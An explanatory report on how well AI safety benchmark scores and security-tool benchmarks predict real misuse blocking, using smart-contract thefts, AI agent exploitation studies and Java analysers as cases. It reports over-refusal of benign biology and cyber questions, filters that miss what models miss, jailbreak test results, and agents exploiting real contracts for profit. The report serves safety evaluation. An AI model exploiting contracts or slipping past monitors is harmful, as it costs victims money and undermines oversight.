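# Do AI safety benchmark scores predict how much real misuse a model's safeguards would block?

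## Benchmark scores and incident coverage explained

A safeguard is anything meant to stop people from using a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for fraud, hacking, weapons development or other harm. Developers and outside researchers test safeguards on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases, and report the share of cases handled correctly as a benchmark score. A safeguard that scores 95% may or may not block about 95% of real misuse. A test's predictive validity is how well its scores forecast the real outcome that people use them to judge.

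Software security researchers can check a tool's real-world performance directly by collecting real attacks and counting how many the tool would have caught. *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2024) found that five automated tools could have prevented only 8% of 127 attacks on cryptocurrency programs. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review, identifies the limited evidence on how well safeguards work in diverse real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers.

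### The layers of a model's safeguards

A large developer usually has three layers of protection. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post on safety preparations for its GPT-6 Astra model, lists refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline abuse detection.

The innermost layer is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model to recognise and decline harmful requests. The next layer consists of classifiers, or filters, that read requests and replies. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several of them running at once, each looking for one type of violation. When a classifier flags a likely request for malware, the system can add instructions that steer the model's reply, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply. In the outer layer, Anthropic monitors accounts over time. It summarises individual interactions and analyses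 the summaries together, because some misuse, such as an automated influence campaign, looks harmful only in aggregate. It can then warn the user or close the account. By that point the model may have answered many of the user's requests, so anyone who counts an account ban as a "block" should also record how much harm came before it.

How much protection a filter adds depends on whether it misses the same requests as the model. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and a filter catches 90%, together they stop 99% when their misses are unrelated, but only 90% when they miss the same requests. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that real filters tend to miss the same requests as the model.

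A published score may also describe only one of the layers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports its main tests of harmful requests on the model alone, without the system-level safeguards that customers' requests pass through. When the same model is released with different safeguards, readers also need to know which release the testers ran to interpret a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two releases with identical weights. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users.

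### How a benchmark produces a score

A typical safety benchmark is a set of prompts, such as requests for a phishing email or bomb-making instructions, sorted by category of harm. A tester sends each prompt to the model, and a judge, often another language model working from a written rubric, labels each response safe or unsafe. The score is the share of responses labeled safe. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on pass-or-fail proportions of this kind, which don't account for how severe a failure is.

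The choice of judge, which labels responses safe or unsafe, can greatly change a benchmark's result. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 open models on the prompts from five popular benchmarks and scored each set of responses with every benchmark's judge. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own judge labelled 97% of the responses unsafe, apparently because it treated almost any answer as harmful. A judge that required specific harmful details labelled about 12% of the same responses unsafe. For eight of the 13 models, changing the judge affected the unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this result suggestive, given the small sample.

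### What incident coverage measures

Incident coverage is the share of incidents in a catalogue that a safeguard would have caught. An incident is a recorded real event in which harm occurred or an attacker succeeded. A misuse incident is one in which a person deliberately used an AI system to cause harm. A chatbot that gives a customer false information may cause real damage, but nobody misused it. A safeguard's record on such failures is poor evidence of how well it would stop someone who is trying to get around it.

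Analysts can compute coverage by count or by loss. Suppose a catalogue holds ten frauds, nine that cost $1 million each and one that cost $90 million. A safeguard that would have caught only the nine small ones has 90% coverage by count and about 9% by loss. Both figures are correct, but a bank's insurer would care about the loss, while a police force responsible for all ten victims might care more about the count.

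Some incidents will be out of scope, meaning that the tool was not designed to detect incidents of that kind. For example, a filter that reads only text cannot catch a fraud that depends on a cloned voice. Such incidents still belong in the total when estimating how much real misuse the safeguard would stop. Leaving them out measures only how well the tool detects the kinds of misuse it was designed to detect.

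### The same detection rates with different weights

A benchmark score and an incident coverage figure are both weighted averages. Sort misuse into kinds, and let dᵢ be the safeguard's detection rate for kind i, the share of cases of that kind that it blocks. Let bᵢ be the share of benchmark cases that belong to kind i, and wᵢ the share of incidents. Then:

benchmark score = Σ bᵢdᵢ

incident coverage = Σ wᵢdᵢ

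Each set of weights adds up to 1. The benchmark's designers choose the bᵢ. The wᵢ are the incident mix, meaning each kind of incident's share of a catalogue, and they depend on what attackers did and which incidents were recorded. For coverage by loss, wᵢ is each kind's share of total losses, provided the safeguard catches large and small incidents of the same kind equally often. A kind of misuse that the benchmark omits has a bᵢ of zero, so a safeguard can fail to block any of it without losing points.

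The made-up example below, with two safeguards and three kinds of misuse, shows how far apart the two averages can be.

| Invented figures | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 | Benchmark score | Incident coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A blocks | 98% | 90% | 20% | 91.3% | 41.8% |
| Safeguard B blocks | 90% | 85% | 60% | 86.8% | 68.0% |
| Benchmark mix | 60% | 35% | 5% | | |
| Incident mix | 10% | 20% | 70% | | |

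Safeguard A's score is 0.60 × 98 + 0.35 × 90 + 0.05 × 20 = 91.3. Its coverage is 0.10 × 98 + 0.20 × 90 + 0.70 × 20 = 41.8. A has a higher benchmark score than B but much lower incident coverage, although A's detection rates are the same in both calculations. If kinds 1 and 2 keep their benchmark proportions to each other, B overtakes A once kind 3 makes up about 15% of incidents, well below the 70% used here. The order can reverse only if each safeguard has a higher detection rate than the other on at least one kind. If B matched or beat A on all three kinds, no mix could put A ahead.

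Real benchmark averages can also hide a large weakness in one category. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the appendix to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, this earlier model gave harmless responses to 97.84% of harmful requests, compared with 99.27% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the gap came from requests about illegal and controlled substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. This difference of over 20 points changed the average by only 1.4 points, which implies that the category made up no more than about 7% of the score. If drug requests made up half of real misuse, the same weakness would lower the share of harmless responses by more than ten points.

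Yu and colleagues propose a correction close to the formula above. They multiply a model's failure rate in each category, one minus its refusal rate, by how common such requests are in real conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, had refusal rates of 97.8% on self-harm and 84.8% on sexual content, a modest difference compared with how often the two came up in real conversations, 0.05% and 5.93%. The formula gives about 1 unsafe answer per hundred thousand queries for self-harm and about 9 per thousand for sexual content, roughly 800 times as many. (The paper prints 1.2 per thousand for sexual content, which does not follow from its own formula.) These weights come from ordinary traffic, however, and a common type of request is not necessarily a common cause of harm, so weighting by misuse incidents could rank the categories very differently.

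Reweighting also assumes that a safeguard blocks real cases of a given kind as often as it blocks test cases of that kind. If rᵢ is the detection rate on the real cases, the gap splits in two:

score − coverage = Σ (bᵢ − wᵢ)dᵢ + Σ wᵢ(dᵢ − rᵢ)

The sum with (bᵢ − wᵢ) is the error from testing the wrong mix, and the sum with (dᵢ − rᵢ) is the error from test cases that are easier or harder than real ones. Better weights remove only the first error. In the invented example, if real attackers phrase kind 2 attempts more carefully, so that A blocks 70% of them instead of the 90% it blocked in testing, its coverage drops another four points, to 37.8%. Test cases can also be harder than real ones. OpenAI built one of its Astra benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic.

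### Level, ranking and change

People who ask whether a score predicts real protection may want to know different things, and a benchmark can be useful for some of these purposes but not others.

A company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs the score to roughly match coverage, so that a safeguard scoring 91% blocks about 91% of misuse. This is the hardest requirement for a benchmark to meet, because the mix of cases, their difficulty and the judge's standard of harm all have to be about right. Safeguard A's score differs from its coverage by almost 50 points.

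A customer choosing between two models needs only the right ranking. Even if every score is too high, the better safeguard will still rank first as long as the scores are inflated by similar amounts. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), a statistical audit of a safety benchmark, found that several underlying traits explain models' responses far better than one does, but it acknowledges that an average can still rank models on overall safety. The ranking is more reliable when the models are far apart. In Khan and Hadfield-Menell's study, the safest and least safe models mostly kept their places whatever the prompts and judge, while one model tuned for finance moved across nine rank positions. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared three benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and found that the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently.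 The benchmarks test different behaviours, so the disagreement does not discredit any of them, but it does make using just one to measure "safety" risky.

When a developer updates a safeguard, its benchmark score can rise while its incident coverage falls. For example, if safeguard B is last year's version and A is its replacement, the score rises by about 4.5 points and coverage falls by 26. As with rankings, this can happen only if the update improved some kinds of detection and damaged others, which is a good reason to publish results by category. The choice of test cases can also favour the newer version. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests (a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's training), against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in a related set of fixed jailbreak tests, the attacking systems had instructions to break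 past GPT models, and OpenAI says that lower scores for those models are to be expected. Some of the measured improvement in those tests may therefore reflect which models the attacks targeted. Small improvements may also be due to chance, because any benchmark is only a sample of possible cases.

### Why coverage needs a false positive rate

A safeguard that blocks every request has perfect incident coverage and a perfect score on harmful prompts, but it is useless because it also blocks every harmless request. Any coverage figure therefore needs to come with a false positive rate, which is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard wrongly blocks. A comparison of two safeguards is fair only when their false positive rates are similar. Because harmful requests are rare, even a safeguard with a low false positive rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. For example,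 if a service receives a million requests a day and 100 are harmful, a filter that blocks 90% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones will stop 90 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

Developers make this trade knowingly. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's classifiers will continue to block some benign uses because it wanted a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the earlier Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions when the testing company Vals AI ran it on ordinary benchmarks of useful work. Mythos Preview refused just 0.06% of the benign requests in Anthropic's own safety tests. The two models have different safeguards, so these figures don't contradict each other. The mix of questions also matters, because a false positive rate is an average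 over all of them. If a test has few biology questions, a filter that blocks them all would barely raise the rate.

Errors are harder to count at the account level. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page records 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but that isn't the false positive rate, which is the share of all harmless accounts that are banned. Reversals also leave out the many people who wrongly lose an account and never appeal.

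## Smart-contract security tools scored against real thefts

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. It can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules without a bank, and people use such programs to trade, lend and borrow cryptocurrency. The compiled code is public, developers usually cannot change it after release, and every transaction stays on the ledger. Each transaction also gives the same result on every computer that runs it, so a researcher can copy the ledger as it stood just before a theft, rerun the theft and see how much money left the contract. Perez and Livshits (2019), in *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities*, call this record a "replayable execution log". Few other crimes let researchers inspect the flawed object, the attack and the loss, so incident coverage is unusually easy to measure here. Whether the method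 carries over to AI misuse depends partly on whether comparable records exist.

### How Chaliasos and colleagues counted

Chaliasos and colleagues started with 181 high-impact attacks on decentralised finance (DeFi), which is financial services built from smart contracts. Zhou and colleagues had already sorted these attacks by cause. Chaliasos and colleagues kept those that used a flaw in a contract's code or in the design of a financial protocol, because that is where developers make their mistakes and security tools look for them. They dropped attacks on the blockchain network, on how its computers reach agreement, and on supporting services. That left 127 attacks, with losses of $2.33 billion.

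To choose the tools, they searched the research literature and the code-sharing site GitHub and found 75. Of these, 51 had public source code, 14 of the 51 had received updates in the past year, and seven of the 14 could run without special input from the user. They settled on five by looking at popularity among practitioners and use in research, and by making sure that each main technique had at least one representative:

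- Solhint is a linter, which compares code with a list of known bad patterns.
- Slither is a static analyser, which reasons about how data moves through a program without running it.
- Mythril and Oyente use symbolic execution, which explores a program's possible paths with algebraic placeholders in place of real inputs.
- ConFuzzius is a fuzzer, which runs the program on large numbers of generated inputs.

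The team made an exception for Oyente, which no longer had an active developer, because so many researchers still compared other tools against it. The team ran the latest version of each tool for up to an hour per contract, on both source code and compiled code if the tool accepted both.

A tool's warnings and a catalogue's attack types rarely have the same names, so several authors independently matched warnings to attacks, revised their matches until they agreed, and consulted the people who had built the catalogue. A warning counted as a hit only if it named the kind of flaw that the thief had used. Two authors then examined every apparent hit separately. Solhint had warned of visibility errors (functions that outsiders can call when they shouldn't be able to) in five of the exploited contracts, and they found that all five warnings were false alarms. Counting them would have raised the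 total from 11 hits to as many as 16.

### Scope and detection within scope

The result splits into two factors:

incident coverage = share of incidents in scope × detection rate within scope

| | In scope | Caught, of those in scope | Incident coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| By count | 32 of 127 (25%) | 11 of 32 (34%) | 11 of 127 (8.7%) |
| By loss | $271.6 million of $2,332 million (11.6%) | $149.8 million of $271.6 million (55%) | 6.4% |

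The paper rounds the 8.7% down to 8%. With so few attacks, chance alone could move any of these shares by several points.

The tighter limit is the range of flaws the tools cover. Even if the five tools had caught every attack of a kind they were built to detect, they would still have missed three-quarters of the attacks, which accounted for 88% of the losses. The two most common causes in the catalogue were missing logic or sanity checks (42 attacks) and manipulation of the price data that a contract relies on (29 attacks). None of the tools had a detector for either. They did have detectors for integer overflow (a number growing too large for the space reserved for it), unhandled errors and reliance on timestamps, but these flaws caused none of the 127 attacks.

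Thirteen of the 127 attacks involved reentrancy flaws. The tools caught 11 of those 13 and none of the other 19 attacks in scope. A contract has a reentrancy flaw if it sends money to another program before updating its own record of who is owed what. The receiving program can then call back into the contract, which still has the old balance recorded and pays again. The best-known case is the 2016 theft from an investment fund called The DAO, which lost 3.6 million ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), worth about $60 million at the time.

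The share of attacks in scope and the detection rate within scope both depend heavily on how researchers define scope. Chaliasos and colleagues counted a kind of flaw as in scope if a tool could detect at least some examples of it, which is generous. Narrowing scope to reentrancy lowers the share in scope from 25% to 10% and raises the detection rate within scope from 34% to 85%, while coverage stays at 8.7%. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 85%, so a detection rate within scope means little without the share in scope. Adding back the 54 attacks that the team dropped at the start would lower coverage by count to about 6%, assuming the tools would have caught none of them.

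Slither caught all 11 detected attacks, Mythril caught one of the same 11, and the other three tools caught none, although each had at least 20 attacks in its scope. Running all five tools, which use four techniques, therefore caught no more attacks than running Slither alone.

### What "could have prevented" assumes

Chaliasos and colleagues write that the tools "could have prevented" these attacks. For that to be true, the tool must have existed when the developers were writing the contract, as the researchers acknowledge in a footnote. The developers must also have run it, noticed the right warning, believed it and fixed the flaw correctly, and the thief must not have found another way in. The team tested up-to-date versions of the tools on older attacks, so some detectors may have been built or improved using knowledge of those attacks. A date hold-out, which tests a tool only on incidents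 that happened after its developers finished it, would remove this advantage.

Slither produced 69 other reentrancy findings on the attacked contracts besides its 11 hits, so users would have had to pick out the right warning from many. Chaliasos and colleagues did not check each of these other findings, but they argue that most must have been false or impossible to exploit, because the contracts held millions of dollars and thieves had a strong incentive to use any real flaw. The test included no contracts known to be safe, so a false positive rate can't be calculated from it.

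An opposite bias makes the tools look less useful than they are, because a catalogue of thefts contains only flaws that survived until a thief found them. If a developer ran Slither, saw a reentrancy warning and fixed the code before release, that flaw led to no theft and isn't in the catalogue. The 8.7% is the share of catalogued thefts that the tools would have caught, and it excludes any thefts they had already prevented.

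The team's survey of 27 developers and 22 auditors helps show how realistic the assumptions are. Auditors review contracts for security before release, and 76% of those surveyed spent no more than a fifth of their audit time on tools. About 52% rated the tools helpful, and 38% gave them one of the two lowest marks out of five. Developers cared most about missed flaws and auditors about false alarms, because auditors have to sort through the warnings. Both groups named logic errors and price manipulation as serious threats that tools handle badly, which fits the catalogue. The survey went to people who work on large protocols, and only 10% of the developers and 16% of the auditors replied. Chaliasos and colleagues also cite an analysis by Groce and colleagues of 23 professional audits by one security company. The auditors used tools in 21 of them, but they explicitly credited an automated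 tool with only 4 of the 246 flaws they reported.

The paper's more optimistic estimate is that semi-automated tools might have prevented 47 of the attacks, which caused $1.12 billion in losses. With these tools, a person writes down a rule that the program must never break, such as "nobody can withdraw more than they deposited", and the software searches for a way to break it. The 47 consist of 42 attacks that exploited missing logic or checks and five that exploited logic errors. Nobody ran the tools on these contracts, so 47 is the number of attacks in scope, and how many the tools would detect is unknown. The team leaves testing the tools, and finding out how hard the rules would be to write, to future work. If semi-automated tools caught the same 34% of attacks within scope as the automated ones, they would stop 16.

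The same is true of the paper's combined figure of 75 preventable attacks, or 59% of the catalogue. The 47 attacks and the 11 that the automated tools caught total only 58, so the 75 must include attacks that the tools were designed to detect but missed.

### How many flagged contracts thieves rob

Perez and Livshits gathered 23,327 contracts that six research projects had flagged as vulnerable, replayed more than 20 million transactions, and looked for signs that anyone had exploited the flaws. They found 463 contracts, or 1.98%, that attackers may have exploited. These possible exploits involved at most 8,487 ether, or 0.27% of the 3.1 million ether that the flagged contracts held. Even that total is probably too high, because a single contract accounts for more than two-thirds of it, and that contract's own developers appear to have attacked it to confirm that the flaw was real.

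The 1.98% and the 8.7% don't conflict, because Perez and Livshits measured the share of flagged contracts that thieves had robbed, and Chaliasos and colleagues measured the share of robbed contracts that the tools flagged correctly. Like any coverage figure, the second measure favours tools that flag almost everything. In *Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts*, Durieux and Abreu (2019) ran nine tools on 47,518 contracts in use on Ethereum, and at least one tool raised a warning on 93% of them. If any warning on a robbed contract counted as a hit, tools like these would seem to have excellent coverage. Chaliasos and colleagues avoided inflating coverage this way by requiring the right kind of warning and then checking it by hand.

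A warning can be correct even if the contract was never robbed. The contract may have been empty, or no thief may have looked. Perez and Livshits found that a few contracts held most of the money, and that the flaws reported in those few were either false alarms or impossible to exploit in practice. *Why Smart Contracts Reported as Vulnerable Were Not Exploited* later examined 4,364 flagged contracts and found 75% of them unexploitable. The remaining 25% is far more than the 2% of flagged contracts that had been exploited, so many usable flaws had apparently gone unused.

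Reentrancy was the only kind of flaw that the tools caught in real thefts, but false alarms about it can far outnumber correct warnings. *Turn the Rudder* (2023) checked the reentrancy warnings that five tools raised on contracts in use, and counted 34 correctly flagged contracts and 21,178 false positives, or about one correct flag in 620. Slither was not among the five tools, so these figures don't show how many false alarms its users would face.

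### The same tools on benchmarks

Before Chaliasos and colleagues, researchers had mostly scored these tools on collections of contracts with known flaws. Durieux and Abreu tested nine tools on 69 such contracts, containing 115 flaws, rather than on a catalogue of thefts. Together the tools found 48 of the flaws (42%), and Mythril, the best single tool, found 27%. A 2021 study by Ren and colleagues didn't use a catalogue of thefts either. It ran six tools on 176 contracts from GitHub, Ethereum's technical proposals and academic papers, following a four-step procedure meant to reduce bias in the comparison.

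The benchmark score of 42% is almost five times the coverage on real attacks, though the two studies used different sets of tools, so the gap isn't exact. Much of the gap exists because the benchmark has a different mix of flaws from the real attacks. Four of its categories (arithmetic errors, bad randomness, manipulated timestamps and unchecked calls) correspond roughly to categories that caused none of the 127 attacks. These four make up 70 of the benchmark's 115 flaws, and 31 of the 48 that the tools found, or about two-thirds. Missing sanity checks and price manipulation, the two largest causes of theft, had no categories of their own in the benchmark.

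The kinds of incidents also change over time. Solidity, the main language for writing smart contracts, has checked for arithmetic overflow automatically since version 0.8.0, so a benchmark full of overflow errors partly reflects the problems of older code. Some benchmark flaws also could not have caused a theft. *Do Automated Fixes Truly Mitigate Smart Contract Exploits?* (2025) tried to exploit all 143 contracts in a later, larger version of the Durieux and Abreu collection and succeeded with 91, or 64%. In most of the others, the flaw was only theoretical, for instance because only the contract's owner could reach it.

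*Where Do Smart Contract Security Analyzers Fall Short?* (Abdelaziz, Alsaghir and Ali, 2026) reports a newer benchmark of six tools on 653 real contracts, of which 378 had a flaw and 275 did not. It covers three kinds of flaw: reentrancy, arithmetic errors and "suicidal" contracts, which a stranger can delete. The team left out price manipulation and attacks that use flash loans (large loans that the borrower repays within one transaction). Citing Chaliasos and colleagues, they say the tools would have scored too close to zero on these for a meaningful comparison. Leaving them out is reasonable for comparing tools with one another, but it means the benchmark excludes some of the most important causes of theft because the tools cannot detect them.

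All three studies tested reentrancy, so we can compare how often a tool detects that flaw in benchmarks and in real thefts.

| Tool | Durieux and Abreu, 8 flaws | Abdelaziz and colleagues, 95 flawed contracts | False positive rate, 90 safe contracts | Real attacks, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slither | 88% | 99% | 18% | 85% (11) |
| Mythril | 62% | 20% | 7% | 8% (1) |
| Oyente | 62% | 97% | 27% | 0% |
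| ConFuzzius | not tested | 98% | 9% | 0% |

Slither's detection rate for reentrancy carried over well from tests to real attacks. It caught few of the attacks overall because reentrancy caused only a tenth of them. ConFuzzius and Oyente failed on real examples of a flaw that they almost always found in tests, so reweighting the benchmark to match real attacks would not have helped. ConFuzzius ranked first and Slither second on Abdelaziz and colleagues' overall accuracy measure for reentrancy, which takes false alarms into account. A buyer who followed that ranking would have chosen ConFuzzius, which caught none of the real thefts, over Slither, which caught 11.

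The way Abdelaziz and colleagues selected their contracts may be part of the explanation. They kept only the 653 of 717 contracts that compiled and ran correctly with all six tools. This excluded any contract that a tool could not process, which in practice would be a miss. On the attacked contracts, ConFuzzius failed more often than any other tool, in some cases because it could not set up the contract for testing. Chaliasos and colleagues did not tune it for each contract because they wanted to measure what practitioners would get with little effort, so an expert might have done better. Complexity probably matters too, since the contracts in the Durieux and Abreu benchmark average about 55 lines of code and the attacked contracts were considerably more complicated than minimal examples.

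Slither's result is evidence against another possible explanation, that developers had already run the popular tools and fixed what they found, leaving only the harder flaws for thieves. That would lower any tool's detection rate on real attacks, but it should have lowered Slither's most, because 77% of the 150 practitioners in Abdelaziz and colleagues' survey had used Slither, more than any other tool. Instead, Slither was the tool whose rate held up.

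In the same survey, about 71% of respondents said that high false positive rates reduced their confidence in a tool, and a third gave false positives as their main reason for ignoring warnings. Roughly two-thirds wanted results within ten minutes. In the reentrancy tests, Slither took just over a second per contract, ConFuzzius took more than nine minutes, and Mythril took about twelve minutes.

### AI agents on a benchmark and on later thefts

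AI agents may have an advantage over these tools because they can read a contract and reason about what its author intended, which could let them find missing checks and faulty logic. In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests agents on flaws that human auditors had found, mostly in public auditing competitions. Two of its tasks are to detect the flaws in a set of contracts and to exploit them on a private test blockchain (OpenAI, *Introducing EVMbench*, 2026). The best agents detected 45.6% of the flaws and exploited 72.2% of a selected subset, though OpenAI's announcement gives 71.0% for exploitation.

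The detection task is the one that resembles incident coverage, because an agent that reviews contracts before release does the same job as Slither. The exploitation task measures what an attacker could do with the model.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested whether these scores carry over to real thefts. About 36 of the benchmark's 40 audits dated from before August 2025, so the answers might have been in the models' training data. The team therefore collected 22 thefts from after mid-February 2026, after the release of every model they tested. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws behind these thefts. In the exploitation task, five agents each attempted all 22 thefts, and none of the 110 attempts succeeded.

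It is surprising that detection should be higher on real thefts than on the benchmark, and the scoring explains much of it. A benchmark audit contains three flaws on average and an agent earns credit for each, while every theft in the new set has exactly one. OpenAI notes that agents sometimes stop after finding a single flaw. That habit costs points on the benchmark but not on the thefts. Peng and colleagues also report how many audits each agent found at least one flaw in, which allows a second comparison:

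| Agent | Share of all benchmark flaws found | Benchmark audits with at least one flaw found | Flaws behind later thefts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.5% | 30 of 40 (75%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, high effort | 22.5% | 19 of 40 (48%) | 13 of 22 (59%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 29.2% | 24 of 40 (60%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GLM-5 | 20.8% | 19 of 40 (48%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools | 37.5% | 30 of 39 (77%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

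Peng and colleagues tested eight agents on the thefts, counting GPT-5.3-Codex at four levels of effort as four agents. Seven of the eight did better on the thefts than on the first benchmark measure, but that measure is harder because it requires finding every flaw in an audit rather than one. Seven also did worse on the thefts than on the second measure, which is easier because any one of several flaws counts, not just the one a thief used. At most, these figures suggest that detection on the thefts was about as hard as on the benchmark for most agents. Gemini was the exception, ranking second of 26 configurations on the benchmark but last of eight on the thefts. Some of the change in rankings may be due to chance, because Peng and colleagues ran most agents only once and a few thefts went ungraded. Neither EVMbench nor the new test penalises false alarms, so both could reward an agent that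 reports far too many flaws.

The best exploitation score fell from 61.1% when Peng and colleagues ran EVMbench themselves to zero on the real thefts. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the task changed along with the contracts. EVMbench sets up its contracts on a clean test chain and gives partial credit for draining part of the money. For the thefts, Peng and colleagues used a copy of the real blockchain from just before each attack. The agent had to gather information about the state of the chain, obtain whatever tokens it needed and finish with a net profit. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is stricter and accounts for part of the gap.

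An earlier experiment suggests that results depend heavily on the test setting. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025, and ran agents on copies of the real blockchain. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model than most of those in Peng and colleagues' exploitation test, exploited 13 of the 20 contracts that thieves had attacked after its training data ended. Ten models together exploited 207 of the 405.

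Thefts outside the training data and a realistic copy of the blockchain were therefore not enough to reduce success to zero. A shortage of time doesn't explain the zero either, because Peng and colleagues allowed six hours per theft and Xiao and colleagues only one. But the two studies used different thefts, and Xiao and colleagues gave each agent a large starting balance and background information about the contract, and counted the best of eight attempts. Without runs that change one condition at a time, nobody can say how much each difference contributed, but the zero is poor evidence that agents of early 2026 could not exploit real contracts. It is also poor evidence about how well EVMbench predicts anything, since we shouldn't expect a benchmark score to predict performance on a different task.

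Peng and colleagues finished their tests on March 8, 2026, and newer models have since attempted a much larger set of real thefts. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 541 of them, again on copies of the real blockchain. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 37.5% on detection and 43.7% on exploitation. The exploitation score is the average share of the original thief's profit that the agent reproduced. This task was easier than Peng and colleagues' because the agents were told the type of flaw and which function contained it. The detection task was harder because an agent had to name both the exact function and the right one of five flaw types. GPT-5.5 got the type right in 56% of cases and the function in 51%, but both in only 37.5%. The drop from Peng and colleagues' 65% to 37.5% therefore doesn't mean that newer models are worse at finding flaws.

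Huang and colleagues also compared older thefts with the 86 that took place in 2025 or later. Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate fell from 36.3% on the older thefts to 20.9% on the recent ones, and its exploitation score fell from 44.9% to 38.8%. They suggest that the models' training data included accounts of the older thefts, which would help more with naming a flaw than with writing a working exploit. They describe all 86 recent thefts as later than any tested model's training data, but this is doubtful because Xiao and colleagues report that the training data for Opus 4.5, an older model, ran to June 2025. If Opus 4.7's training data included some of the 2025 thefts, the effect of prior exposure could be larger than the measured drop. The scores may also have fallen because the recent thefts are harder.

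AI agents' scores can also differ sharply depending on whether they are based on the number of thefts or the amount of money lost. Xiao and colleagues found that agents could reproduce 19 of the thefts that took place after the models' training data ended, for a simulated total of $4.6 million. Two of the 19 accounted for 92% of the money.

The strictest date hold-out is to test agents on contracts before any theft has happened. Xiao and colleagues ran two agents, using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in simulation on 2,849 recently released contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two new, profitable flaws, worth $3,694 in total, and the GPT-5 run cost $3,476. Four days after one of these flaws was found, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000, so the AI system could not have read about the theft before finding the flaw. But the experiment cannot give a coverage figure,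 because nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed.

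## Other security tools on test suites, real flaws and real attacks

Thefts from smart contracts are unusual because anyone can rerun them. When attackers break into ordinary software, the public often never learns which flaw they used or what they took, so researchers who want real test cases mostly use known flaws instead of recorded attacks. They find these flaws through the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, a public list that gives each disclosed flaw an identifier, such as CVE-2018-9159. Researchers can use the identifier to find the program versions that contain the flaw and the change that fixed it, then run a tool on the code from before the fix. A companion list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts flaws by type, so researchers can check whether a tool's warning names the right type.

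A tool's detection rate on CVEs, which are publicly listed flaws, shows whether its scores from test suites carry over to real code. It doesn't measure the share of incidents the tool would catch, because attackers use only a small share of the listed flaws.

### Seven Java tools on planted and real flaws

Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, tested seven static analysers on both artificial and real flaws. The artificial flaws came from the OWASP Benchmark, a public suite of 1,415 cases with a planted flaw and 1,325 harmless lookalikes. The real flaws came from 165 open-source programs that the team assembled, each with one CVE flaw whose location three security experts had checked. A tool was credited with finding a real flaw only if it flagged a method (a named block of code) that contained the flaw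 and reported the correct type of flaw.

The table gives each tool's F1 score on the artificial suite. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flaws found and the share of warnings that are correct. The last column counts the hits where the warning disappeared when the tool ran again on the repaired program.

| Tool | F1 on the artificial suite | Real flaws found, of 165 | Hits that disappeared after the fix |
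|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 84.4% | 1 (0.6%) | 0 |
| SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs | 82.8% | 17 (10.3%) | 1 |
| Semgrep | 79.8% | 9 (5.5%) | 5 |
| CodeQL | 49.0% | 11 (6.7%) | 6 |
| Horusec | 29.7% | 21 (12.7%) | 15 |
| SonarQube | 27.0% | 9 (5.5%) | 4 |
| Insider | 13.9% | 4 (2.4%) | 0 |

To reach an F1 of 84.4%, Contrast must have found at least 73% of the planted flaws, but it found only one of the 165 real ones. The difference between F1 and a detection rate can't explain that gap.

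The evidence on ranking is weaker. Contrast came first on the suite and last on real flaws. The rank correlation is about zero across all seven tools and about 0.5 without Contrast. With so few tools, either figure could be due to chance.

SpotBugs came second on both tests, but 16 of its 17 warnings remained after developers fixed the flaw, so its matching ranks may not show that the suite predicted real performance. The remaining warnings might have led a reviewer to the right method, but they appeared whether or not the code was safe. Horusec, which mostly searches for simple text patterns, did better than tools that trace how data moves through a program, and 15 of its 21 warnings disappeared after the fix.

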